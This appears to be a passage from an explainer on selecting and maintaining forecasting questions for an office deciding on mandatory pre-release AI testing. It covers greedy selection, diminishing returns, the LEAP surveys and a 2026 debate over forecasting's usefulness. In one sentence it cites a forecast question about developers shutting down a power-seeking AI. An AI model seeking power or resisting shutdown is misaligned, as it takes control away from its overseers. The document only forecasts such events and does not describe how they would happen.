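| **Missed danger:** do testers hired by the office find a danger in a released model that its developer missed? | Testing | 40% | 58% / 28% | 9.0% | 85% | 100% | 7.7% |
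| **Shutdown:** does an AI-run attack close a hospital, port or power company for a day? | Harm | 25% | 64% / 32% | 8.0% | 90% | 100% | 7.2% |
| **Costly attack:** does an AI-run attack cost one company £500 million? | Harm | 30% | 61% / 31% | 7.9% | 85% | 100% | 6.7% |
| **Effect of the rule:** do the two teams estimate a reduction of at least two points? | Testing | 40% | 55% / 30% | 6.3% | 95% | 100% | 5.9% |
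| **Voluntary access:** do all five leading developers let outsiders test each major model before release? | Cooperation | 50% | 29% / 51% | 5.0% | 90% | 100% | 4.5% |
| **Withheld model:** does a developer keep a model out of some country for 90 days because of testing rules? | Cost | 20% | 20% / 45% | 4.2% | 80% | 100% | 3.3% |
| **Slow tests:** do outside tests take more than 30 days on average? | Cost | 30% | 26% / 46% | 3.5% | 80% | 100% | 2.8% |
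| **Disaster:** does a released model cause 1,000 deaths by the end of 2030? | Harm | 10% | 85% / 35% | 9.4% | 90% | 15% | 1.3% |
| **New record:** does a new model set a record on a named hacking test? | Harm | 95% | 40.5% / 30.5% | 0.2% | 98% | 100% | 0.2% |
| **US objection:** does the US ask developers not to share unreleased models with foreign testers? | Cooperation | 20% | 36% / 41% | 0.2% | 95% | 100% | 0.2% |

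The answer to the disaster question would provide the most information, but the question has one of the lowest scores. It can't resolve "no" until the end of 2030, so the office will probably have only a forecast on decision day. The raters guess that this forecast will contain 15% of the information in the final answer.

### The first four picks

The office now chooses questions one at a time, each time taking the candidate that would add the most to those already chosen. The table tracks the gain from each of the six leading candidates, in percentage points.

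| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed danger | 7.7 (chosen) | | | |
| Shutdown | 7.2 | 7.2 (chosen) | | |
| Costly attack | 6.7 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Effect of the rule | 5.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 (chosen) |
| Voluntary access | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 (chosen) | |
| Withheld model | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The costly attack question has the third-highest score but is not chosen because it mostly repeats the shutdown question. Both depend on how well criminals can use AI agents, and the raters put the correlation between the two answers at 0.7. Once the office knows whether there was a shutdown, the answer to the costly attack question would remove only another 1.3% of the office's uncertainty, instead of 7.9%. There is also a 10% chance that the organisers annul the shutdown question, in which case the costly attack question would remove the full 7.9%.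 Its expected information is therefore 0.9 × 1.3% + 0.1 × 7.9% = 2.0%, and its 85% chance of resolving cleanly reduces this to 1.7%.

The question about the rule's effect overlaps less with the missed-danger question (correlation 0.2). Its score falls from 5.9 to 3.9 points, but it still takes fourth place. The other overlaps are too small to affect the first four picks.

For more than two questions, a computer can use the general formula that Das and Kempe (2011) give in *Submodular meets Spectral*:

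share of variance explained = bᵀC⁻¹b,

where b lists each question's correlation with the target outcome and C is the table of correlations between the questions.

The four picks have a combined expected gain of 23.3 points. Taking the four highest scores from the first table would have given 20.5, because the costly attack question would have replaced the one on voluntary access.

The office can also check whether the four answers would affect its decision. Suppose all four questions resolve and their answers are independent once you know whether the rule is a good one. Across the 16 possible combinations of answers, the office would have about a one-in-three chance of requiring testing, and its chance of making the better choice would rise from 60% to 72%.

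### What this procedure guarantees

Computer scientists call this procedure greedy selection because it takes the largest immediate gain at every step. The alternative is to compare every possible set, but there are about 32 trillion ways to choose 24 questions from 48. Greedy selection needs only 876 calculations of a candidate's gain. In the ten-candidate example, greedy selection finds the best of the 210 possible sets of four.

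It won't always do so, but a theorem from 1978 limits the loss. *Probably Approximately Correct Greedy Maximization with Efficient Bounds on Information Gain* (2016) explains that greedy selection gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value if two conditions hold. Adding a question must never reduce the total, and a question must never add more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. The second condition is called submodularity, or diminishing returns.

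To prove the guarantee, suppose the best set has L questions. Adding all of them to the office's current set would close the gap between its total and the best total. With diminishing returns, at least one of them must close at least 1/L of that gap by itself, and the greedy pick does at least as well. After L picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/L)^L of the best total. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least 68% of the best total with four questions and 64% with 24.

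*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) proves that information gain, measured by entropy, meets these conditions if the indicators are independent once you know the target. It also proves that no fast method can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

AI questions often break this independence condition. The shutdown and costly attack questions would still be related even if the office knew whether the rule was a good one, because both depend on the skill of criminals. Here the overlap only reduces gains, so the 63% guarantee still holds for the office's variance measure. But a relationship between questions can also increase the gain from adding one. Suppose a question about the number of reported AI incidents explains 8% of the variance, and one about the share of incidents that companies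 report explains none of it by itself. If their answers have a correlation of 0.7, adding the reporting question after the incident question explains another 7.7%, because it helps separate a rise in harm from a rise in reporting.

Das and Kempe measure how far a problem departs from diminishing returns with a number γ, which is at least 1 when returns do diminish. The guarantee for variance explained is 1 − e^(−γ), which is 39% when γ is 0.5. In their experiments, greedy selection often did well even with highly correlated variables. The choice of measure matters too. Specialists in experimental design, the study of which observations to collect, distinguish between reducing entropy and reducing average squared error. *Submodular Observation Selection and Information Gathering for Quadratic Models* (2019) finds only a weaker form of diminishing returns for a measure of average squared error.

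Greedy selection can fail completely when questions are informative only in combination. Krause and Guestrin's example amounts to tossing two fair coins and trying to learn whether they match. Seeing one coin doesn't change the odds of a match, so greedy selection has no reason to choose it, although seeing both would give the answer. The office can reduce this risk by also scoring combinations that experts suggest. Experts in the conditional trees study often thought in combinations. Out of 25 questions about alignment, McCaslin and colleagues list ten that joined different themes, and eight of these used "and".

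Decision value creates a similar problem. Neither the withheld model question nor the slow tests question has any decision value on its own, because their more encouraging answers would raise the office's belief only to 45% and 46%, respectively. If both resolve no, however, the belief reaches 51% and the office requires testing. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014), Krause and Guestrin prove that decision value need not have diminishing returns, because several observations may be necessary to justify a change of action. The office should therefore use information to choose questions, then check the whole set against the decision, as it did with the first four.

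Estimating every overlap would be tedious because 48 candidates form 1,128 pairs. A shortcut called lazy greedy selection keeps each candidate's last known gain and recalculates it only when that candidate reaches the top of the list. In the example, this takes five recalculations after the first pick instead of 24. The shortcut assumes that a candidate's gain never rises as other questions are added to the set, so the office should separately check questions like the one about reporting.

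Some questions also take longer than others. When options differ in the resources they use, Krause and Guestrin recommend dividing each option's gain by the resources it uses. If forecasters needed 40 minutes for the missed danger question, its initial gain would be 3.8 points per slot, and the shutdown question would come first.

### Reserving slots

The office doesn't fill all 24 slots by score. It divides them as follows:

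| Slots | Use |
|---|---|
| 14 | Highest gain for this decision |
| 3 | Answers due between 2028 and 2030 |
| 4 | Two questions proposed by supporters of the rule and two by opponents |
| 3 | Left empty for events during the year |

These reservations reduce the total gain less than one might expect, because later picks add little. In the example, the largest remaining gain falls from 7.7 points to under 2 by the seventh pick. If the 15th pick would add half a point and gains never rise, giving up the last ten picks loses at most five points.

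The set includes distant questions because the office will have to review its choice. A forecast of a disaster by 2030 has little effect on a decision in 2027, but the office will want a record of how that forecast changed. It should use at least one of the three slots for a question about laws elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, argues that how the state carries out the law will affect AI governance around the world. If the main developers' home governments come to require good independent tests, the office's own rule may add little.

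The empty slots allow for events that nobody thought to ask about. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration had asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, but reversed that decision by October. An office that had chosen all its questions that summer might have had none about this. The office in our example can fill one empty slot every three months, scoring questions the same way but with updated beliefs. There is some evidence for choosing questions in stages. When Krause and Guestrin selected times of day for temperature readings, plans that adapted to earlier readings beat fixed selections by the most when they could take many readings.

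The slots for supporters and opponents keep questions whose value is hidden when the raters' answers are averaged. The US objection question scores only 0.2%, but suppose half the raters would move to 60% after a yes, because voluntary testing would no longer be possible and the office would need a rule. The other half would move to 12%, because developers would probably withdraw their models rather than defy the US government. The average is 36%, close to the starting belief of 40%, but the question's information value is about 4% for the first group and 8% for the second. It therefore gets a reserved slot, and the office asks both groups to explain their reasoning before anyone forecasts it.

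McCaslin and colleagues also used quotas for their shortlist, rather than a single cutoff for information. They made sure to include questions that were informative to superforecasters, to experts, to both, or for narrowing the disagreement between the two groups. Karger and colleagues explain that such a set should cover the main routes to an outcome without giving forecasters so many questions that they lose track.

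### Rebuilding the set to rank forecasters

Suppose the office instead wants to find the best of its 40 forecasters, so it can consult them on later decisions. It drops the question on the rule's effect, which has no factual answer, and the disaster question, which resolves too late. Of the two questions about attacks, it keeps only the shutdown question, because that one is more likely to resolve cleanly. Almost everyone expects a new hacking record, so the office rewrites that question to ask whether the best score will pass a specific level, chosen so that forecasters disagree on the answer.

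The US objection question becomes much more useful. The raters disagree about what a yes would mean for the rule, but scoring a forecast on the question doesn't require agreement about that.

The largest change is in the range of subjects. Six questions on each of four drivers would be equivalent to only 9.6 independent questions if answers within each group had a correlation of 0.3. The office therefore adds questions that have little to do with the rule, on subjects such as chip prices, court cases and company revenues. Most of these would have scored close to zero in the original set.

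Even 24 fully independent questions are too few for a fine ranking. In the earlier example of events that happen 70% of the time, the office could detect only errors of about 37 points or more. Spending the same eight hours on 96 five-minute questions would lower that threshold to 18 points. The shorter questions would test quick judgment more than careful research, so they suit an office that will later want quick judgments.

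Krause and Guestrin's experiments show how much the two aims can conflict. They compared two ways of choosing sensors to predict temperatures in different parts of a laboratory. One was to choose the sensors whose readings were most uncertain given those already chosen, much as a designer might choose questions to rank forecasters. The other was to choose the sensors that revealed most about the temperatures they wanted to know. Five sensors chosen by the second method gave better predictions than 20 chosen by the first. With traffic data, random selection gave slightly more information than the first method. An office with both aims should therefore use a separate set of quick questions to rank forecasters.

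### How errors affect the picks

The office's scores are guesses by eight people, so the office should check which picks depend on small differences. The shutdown question would lose its place to the costly attack question if its information were 7% lower. Either way, the office would choose one of the two early, and the other would then add little. The office can therefore be confident that it needs a question about attacks, but much less confident about which one.

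Other picks have more room for error. The missed danger question would stay in the first four even if its information were a third lower. The voluntary access question would drop out if its information fell by 27%, and the question about the effect of the rule would drop out if its gain fell by 15%. The costly attack question would enter the first four if its correlation with the shutdown question were below about 0.3. To enter, the disaster question would need nearly half of its information to be available by decision day, even if it didn't overlap with any other question.

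If each final gain has an independent error of around 30%, there is about a 35% chance that the withheld model question is really better than the one about the rule's effect. Choosing the wrong one would probably make little difference, because their estimated gains differ by only 0.6 points. Large errors matter more, such as missing a driver altogether or giving every rater the same misleading background document.

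Errors in the estimated gains quickly weaken the formal guarantee. Krause and Guestrin show that if each estimate can be wrong by ε, greedy selection of L questions may lose a further 2Lε. With 24 questions and errors of one percentage point, that loss could be 48 points. The guaranteed result would then be above zero only if the best set could explain more than three quarters of the office's uncertainty.

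A better check is to repeat the selection many times with random samples of the raters and count how often each question is selected. McCaslin and colleagues did something similar with their ratings. Among the questions resolving after 2030, superforecasters gave the highest average to one about AI killing a million people, but it scored higher than other questions in only 67% of resampled comparisons. A question about developers shutting down a power-seeking AI had a quarter of that average but scored higher in 87% of its comparisons, because its score depended less on one person. The office should keep the questions that are selected in almost every sample and treat the rest as tied.

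Simple quotas can settle those ties, and sometimes the whole selection. If the office had taken the highest-scoring question from each of its four drivers, it would have chosen missed danger, shutdown, voluntary access and withheld model. Their combined gain is 22.7 points, or 97% of what the formula achieved, and the office would not have had to estimate any correlations. Krause and Guestrin found a similar result when they chose among 24 hourly temperature readings. When they could use fewer than about half of the readings, the best possible selection reduced uncertainty by only several percent more than evenly spaced readings did.

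Quotas work well when the drivers matter about equally and questions within each driver overlap heavily. They do worse when one driver hardly matters. If the office had already established that the rule would cost almost nothing, the two questions about cost would be nearly worthless, and one question per driver would achieve only 83% of the formula's gain. Greedy selection isn't always close to the best either. On a task of locating regions of DNA, Krause and Guestrin's optimal method made 25% fewer errors with six observations than the greedy one did. For an office with eight raters and a year to decide, it makes sense to discard any driver that couldn't change the decision, share most of the slots among the others, and use the formula to look for duplicates.

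## Checking whether the set informed anyone

The office's 24 questions won't all stay useful until it decides in December 2027. A data source may close, an outcome may become almost certain, or one model release may settle several questions in a week. The office already plans to fill an empty slot every three months, and it can use those occasions to check the whole set for five problems. The cut-offs in the table are rules of thumb.

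| Problem | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Annulments | Two questions fail for the same reason, or the annulled questions had unusually high or low forecasts | Ask again with a different kind of source, and publish the last forecast before the annulment |
| Stuck near 0% or 100% | The median stays below 3% or above 97% for two reviews, and few forecasters disagree | Change the date or threshold, unless the unlikely answer would change the decision |
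| Early answers | The result is close to the median forecast with most of the time still to run | Add a harder version while the old question is still open |
| Groups that resolve together | Forecasts on several questions keep moving together | Score them as one group, and give the next free slot to another driver |
| Unexpected updates | After an answer, beliefs about the target move much more or less than forecasters had said | Recalculate the value of the remaining questions |

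In a set this small, the number of annulments is weak evidence of the underlying annulment rate. If 4% of questions are annulled on average, a set of 24 has about a 7% chance of three or more annulments, and if 8% are, the chance is about 30%. The reasons for annulment matter more, because annulments can bias the remaining results. Suppose half of all questions about AI incidents would resolve yes, but in half of those cases an agency stops publishing the data because it is embarrassing. Only a third of the remaining questions will resolve yes, which will make AI look safer than it is.

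A question can be uninformative because of its deadline rather than its subject. Two Metaculus users, clearthis and Caracoa, set a July 2025 deadline for *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, and the median forecast was 1%. AI solved one of the problems 14 months after the deadline. A deadline two years later would have made the question much more informative.

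The office can often spot linked questions before they resolve. If forecasters raise their answers to the same five questions after every major model release, those questions probably share a cause. Results provide a rougher check, since ten independent questions that each have a 50% chance of a yes will produce nine or more matching answers only about 2% of the time. If nine or more do match, either the questions are linked or the forecasts were all wrong in the same direction.

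### Answers that arrive years early

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of experts, has repeatedly had this problem. In the fourth survey, open from 20 November to 20 December 2025, experts forecast the best score any model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

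The miss was real, but its size is uncertain. A reader pointed out that the problem set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models at the time of the survey had solved one each. Five out of 15 is consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The question also uses the best score so far, so one lucky result raises the answer permanently. If four models each had a long-run success rate of 20%, and their results were independent, there would be about a 51% chance that at least one solved five or more. A designer can reduce the effect of luck by requiring a minimum number of problems or averaging scores across several problem sets.

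In its eighth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to both year-end forecasts.

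The same survey asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Getting from Mythos's result to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, so a date at the end of 2030 implies that the horizon would double only about once every three years. A designer who sees a figure like that should prepare a replacement question immediately. Recording when each person answered would also help, because those who answered after 8 May could have known about Mythos.

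Another early answer was about forecasting itself. A survey that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published in February 2026 included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters on FRI's ForecastBench benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that FRI's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. By July, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This means the data could not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it.

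These examples also exaggerate how badly the forecasters have done. When a question asks whether something will happen by 2030, it can resolve early only as a yes. Suppose ten such questions each have a 50% chance of a yes, and half of those that resolve yes do so by the end of 2026. Two or three questions will have resolved by then, all of them yes. Someone who answered 90% to everything will have a Brier score of 0.01, while someone who correctly answered 50% will have 0.25. Once all ten have resolved, their expected scores will be 0.41 and 0.25. FRI hopes to use LEAP to find out who is most accurate about AI, so it should compare forecasters only on questions whose deadlines have passed. Asking for a probability by the end of each year would provide such deadlines sooner.

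### The Millennium Prize question

In its second survey, in August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's answers as 10%, 20% and 60%.

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem less than a year after the survey closed. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. The proof passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library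 endorsed that proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) does not appear to have resolved the question, and its rules don't yet allow it to resolve as "yes". FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof published in mid-2027 could not qualify before mid-2029, and one published after 2028 would be too late for the 2030 deadline. Clay has so far recognised only one Millennium problem as solved, and it awarded the prize more than seven years after the proof was published.

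In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute called its process "deliberately unhurried" (*Navier-Stokes Announcement*, 2026). Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain it, and the institute expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). So the 2030 question could still resolve no, years after AI did what its headline describes. Forecasters may never learn why, because the institute's prize rules (2022) keep records of its deliberations private for 50 years unless its board and scientific advisers agree to release them.

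People could also dispute the AI's share of the work. AI would count as having "substantially assisted" only if five specialists agreed that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. OpenAI's agents relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who might eventually have finished the proof themselves. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

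FRI should have seen from the 2027 forecast that many experts were answering the question's headline rather than its detailed rules. A yes by the end of 2027 required publication by the end of 2025, less than four months after the survey. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave a yes a 2% chance because of the two-year rule. The median expert gave 10%, so at least half of the experts gave 10% or more to an outcome the rules had almost excluded. A question designer can include a date like this to test whether people have read the rules.

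The 20% forecast for 2030 is therefore hard to interpret. One expert may have thought a proof by 2028 was 25% likely and that Clay would then be 80% likely to approve it in time. Another may have reversed the two figures. Both would have answered 20%, but only the first should have been surprised in September. According to LEAP's report on the survey, many people with low forecasts cited the two-year rule, while those with high forecasts tended to interpret "substantially assist" broadly and often cited a prediction by the head of Google DeepMind.

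FRI could fix this by keeping the original question and adding two more. It could ask whether a proof checker will verify an AI proof of another Millennium problem, to measure progress in AI, and when Clay will recognise the existing proofs, to measure how quickly the institution acts. Another version of the question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. That date can't be compared directly with LEAP's forecasts, even though a newspaper might describe both questions in the same words.

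### Repeating and replacing questions

Replacing a question can create a false trend. Suppose the office has four questions about harm, with forecasts of 20%, 25%, 30% and 45%, which average 30%. The last one resolves, and the office replaces it with a harder one at 15%. The average falls to 22.5%, although nobody has become less worried.

Statisticians who compile price indices have the same difficulty when shops stop selling a product. They can measure price changes using only the products on sale in both periods, then link the changes together. The office can do the same if it asks the old and new questions together for at least one round, so it should add the harder question before the old one resolves. It should also keep a core of perhaps six questions whose wording never changes, and give each reworded question a new name.

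Changes in who answers can mislead in the same way. In its eighth survey, FRI repeated a question from its first, nine months earlier, about how high AI's impact would rank by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. FRI compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

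FRI found that 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. If those are shares of the 264, about 40 people rose by that much and 29 fell, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence for a shift comes from the averages and from the share of matched experts who considered level 8 most likely, which rose from 38% to 53%.

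Records of what forecasters saw matter as much as records of what they answered. For a question about jobs, FRI gave panellists a table that listed 4,530,000 workers in its sample of blue-collar occupations in May 2024. The correct total was 4,178,000. The wrong figure implied growth of 11% in a year, although the text correctly gave 2.67%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* keeps the mistaken total in its copy of the question and corrects it in a footnote. If FRI had replaced the number without a note, nobody could later tell whether a change in forecasts came from new evidence or from the corrected table.

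A designer should also store the dates of the forecast, the event and the resolution separately. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts from three AI systems. One answered on 16 June and another between 7 and 27 July, so the later system had up to six weeks of extra news. The page records when Metaculus resolved or annulled each question, which may be well after the event. For the Millennium Prize question, the gap may be several years.

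### Did people update as they said they would?

The value of an indicator depends on how much people say its answer would change their forecast, so the office should check whether the forecast changes by that much. Suppose the health service's analysts said that an attack on a foreign hospital network would raise their forecast from 10% to 30%. The attack happens, and they raise it to 18%. That is 40% of the increase they predicted, but other news may have reassured them in the meantime. Asking for the forecast just before and just after the answer leaves less time for other news. The analysts can also write down any other events that influenced them.

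FRI and METR have collected forecasts that would allow such a check. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how fast AI would progress and how it would affect society, given several hypothetical results. If one of those results occurs, researchers can ask the same people again. With 18 people, they could detect only a large difference between how much people said they would update and how much they did.

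Repeated surveys also help to separate real learning from noise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that LEAP may be able to do this and to identify who updates well, but doesn't explain how. One method uses the variance of a forecast, p(1 − p). If someone updates consistently, the squared changes in their forecast should on average add up to the fall in its variance. A move from 50% to 90% has a squared change of 0.16, which matches the fall in variance from 0.25 to 0.09. If someone instead goes from 40% to 60%, back to 40% and up to 60% again, the squared changes add up to 0.12 but the variance hasn't fallen. One person's record proves little, but if the squared changes across a whole panel add up to much more than the fall in variance, the panel is probably reacting to noise.

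Consistent forecasters also shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next update. All the groups in LEAP's eighth survey raised their estimates of AI's impact. Doing so once is unremarkable, but if they do it again in each of the next four surveys, the panel is reacting too slowly, and the office should adjust its forecasts upwards.

### The 2026 dispute over usefulness

A question set can pass all these checks without affecting anyone's decision. In 2026 a former top forecaster on Manifold argued that this is what usually happens, and that charitable funders should stop paying for forecasting. He estimated that effective altruist funders had spent nearly $100 million on it. Campaigners for farm animals can count the hens they have freed from cages, and malaria charities can estimate the lives they have saved, but he could find no comparable case of forecasts leading to a demonstrably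 better decision.

He accepts that early grants may have been reasonable gambles, but says funders who gamble must stop when the bets fail. He also argues that if forecasts were really useful, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions, not to platforms and software. He is arguing against his own interests, since he has made money on prediction markets and would gain status if people valued forecasting more.

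FRI's chief executive replied that he shared many of these concerns and that the impact of forecasting research was still far from what he had hoped. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose benefits are also diffuse. His clearest public example of impact is Coefficient Giving's grant programme for better AI benchmarks. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found that progress on benchmarks didn't explain the disagreement about AI's impact, and he says FRI learned that this finding played a role in the programme's launch. The programme's public description cites the tournament.

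This is reasonable evidence that forecasts contributed to a decision, but it doesn't show that the funder would have decided differently without them. The example is unusual because Coefficient Giving helped pay for LEAP, and a funder that already believes in forecasting is probably easier to influence than a ministry. The finding that mattered seems to have been that a popular kind of question couldn't settle the dispute, which the funder could act on without knowing which forecaster was most accurate.

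FRI's other main examples are confidential. Its chief executive says its work has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models' capabilities, advice to senior US national security officials, and research at American and British agencies. FRI has shown case studies to its funders, who can judge them better than outsiders. Everyone else has to rely on FRI's own account, and FRI has an interest in appearing influential. Critics in the discussion added that influence can be harmful, and one argued that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk may have made companies' safety policies worse.

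The Swift Centre's director, who used to advise the UK Treasury, blames the way government works for forecasts going unused. He says senior officials often don't know which risks they should be examining, so a precise probability for one risk doesn't help them. If a paper for a minister includes a percentage, the minister's private office or a senior official may send it back as too technical, and the minister never sees it. He worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. Most of the officials he asked about large forecasting reports laughed and said they had no time to read them, and others had never heard of the forecasting platforms. He regards a better-reasoned policy memo as a success even if the final advice stays the same.

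He also has an interest, since he offers training and has struggled to get it funded. But his account suggests a remedy other than closing the field down. People building AI forecasting tools told him that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities. If so, designers should spend more time with officials before writing any questions, and give them a sentence about what to do at each threshold instead of a bare percentage. The Manifold forecaster's advice to begin with the problem supports much the same approach.

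### Evidence that a question mattered

Citations and page views show that someone noticed a forecast. Repeated requests from the same office, especially if it pays, are better evidence that the forecasts are useful, because busy people seldom ask again for something that didn't help them. None of these measures shows that a forecast changed a decision.

A record dated before forecasting begins would be much more convincing. The office should write down what it would do today and which answers would change its mind. In the worked example, it would leave testing voluntary unless its belief in the rule rose above 50%, and four answers gave it roughly a one-in-three chance of changing course. If it then kept testing voluntary, that alone would be weak evidence about whether the forecasts were useful. But if ten offices with similar odds all kept to their original plans, the probability of that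 happening by chance would be under 2%. Either the questions were less relevant than the designers calculated, or officials ignored the answers.

The record can also show which question mattered. If the answer to the missed-danger question moved the office's estimate from 40% to 58%, and no other answer moved it past the threshold, the office could name that question as the reason for its choice. Questions that officials never mention over several decisions are candidates for replacement, even if their calculated value is high.

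Organisations that make many similar decisions can run an experiment to test whether forecasts change them. Suppose a funder has 200 grant applications, records a provisional decision on each, and then gives its staff forecasts for a random half. If staff change 10% of their decisions without forecasts and 25% with them, the difference is about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. Showing that the changes were improvements would take many more grants, because only about 15 of the 100 decisions would have changed because of the forecasts. A commenter in the 2026 dispute who works on a forecasting platform for social scientists knew of no finished randomised trial of this kind, but was working on one.

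A government deciding once on a testing law can't run such an experiment, but it could ask two teams of officials to write advice separately, one with the forecasts and one without, and have a third person compare the two. For confidential work like FRI's, an outside reviewer could read the dated advice from before and after the forecasts arrived and publish only a judgment of whether the decision changed. The same commenter similarly suggested that forecasting groups pool their private cases and describe them to an outside observer. This would let funders and critics argue about the same evidence without revealing what the companies or agencies had decided.
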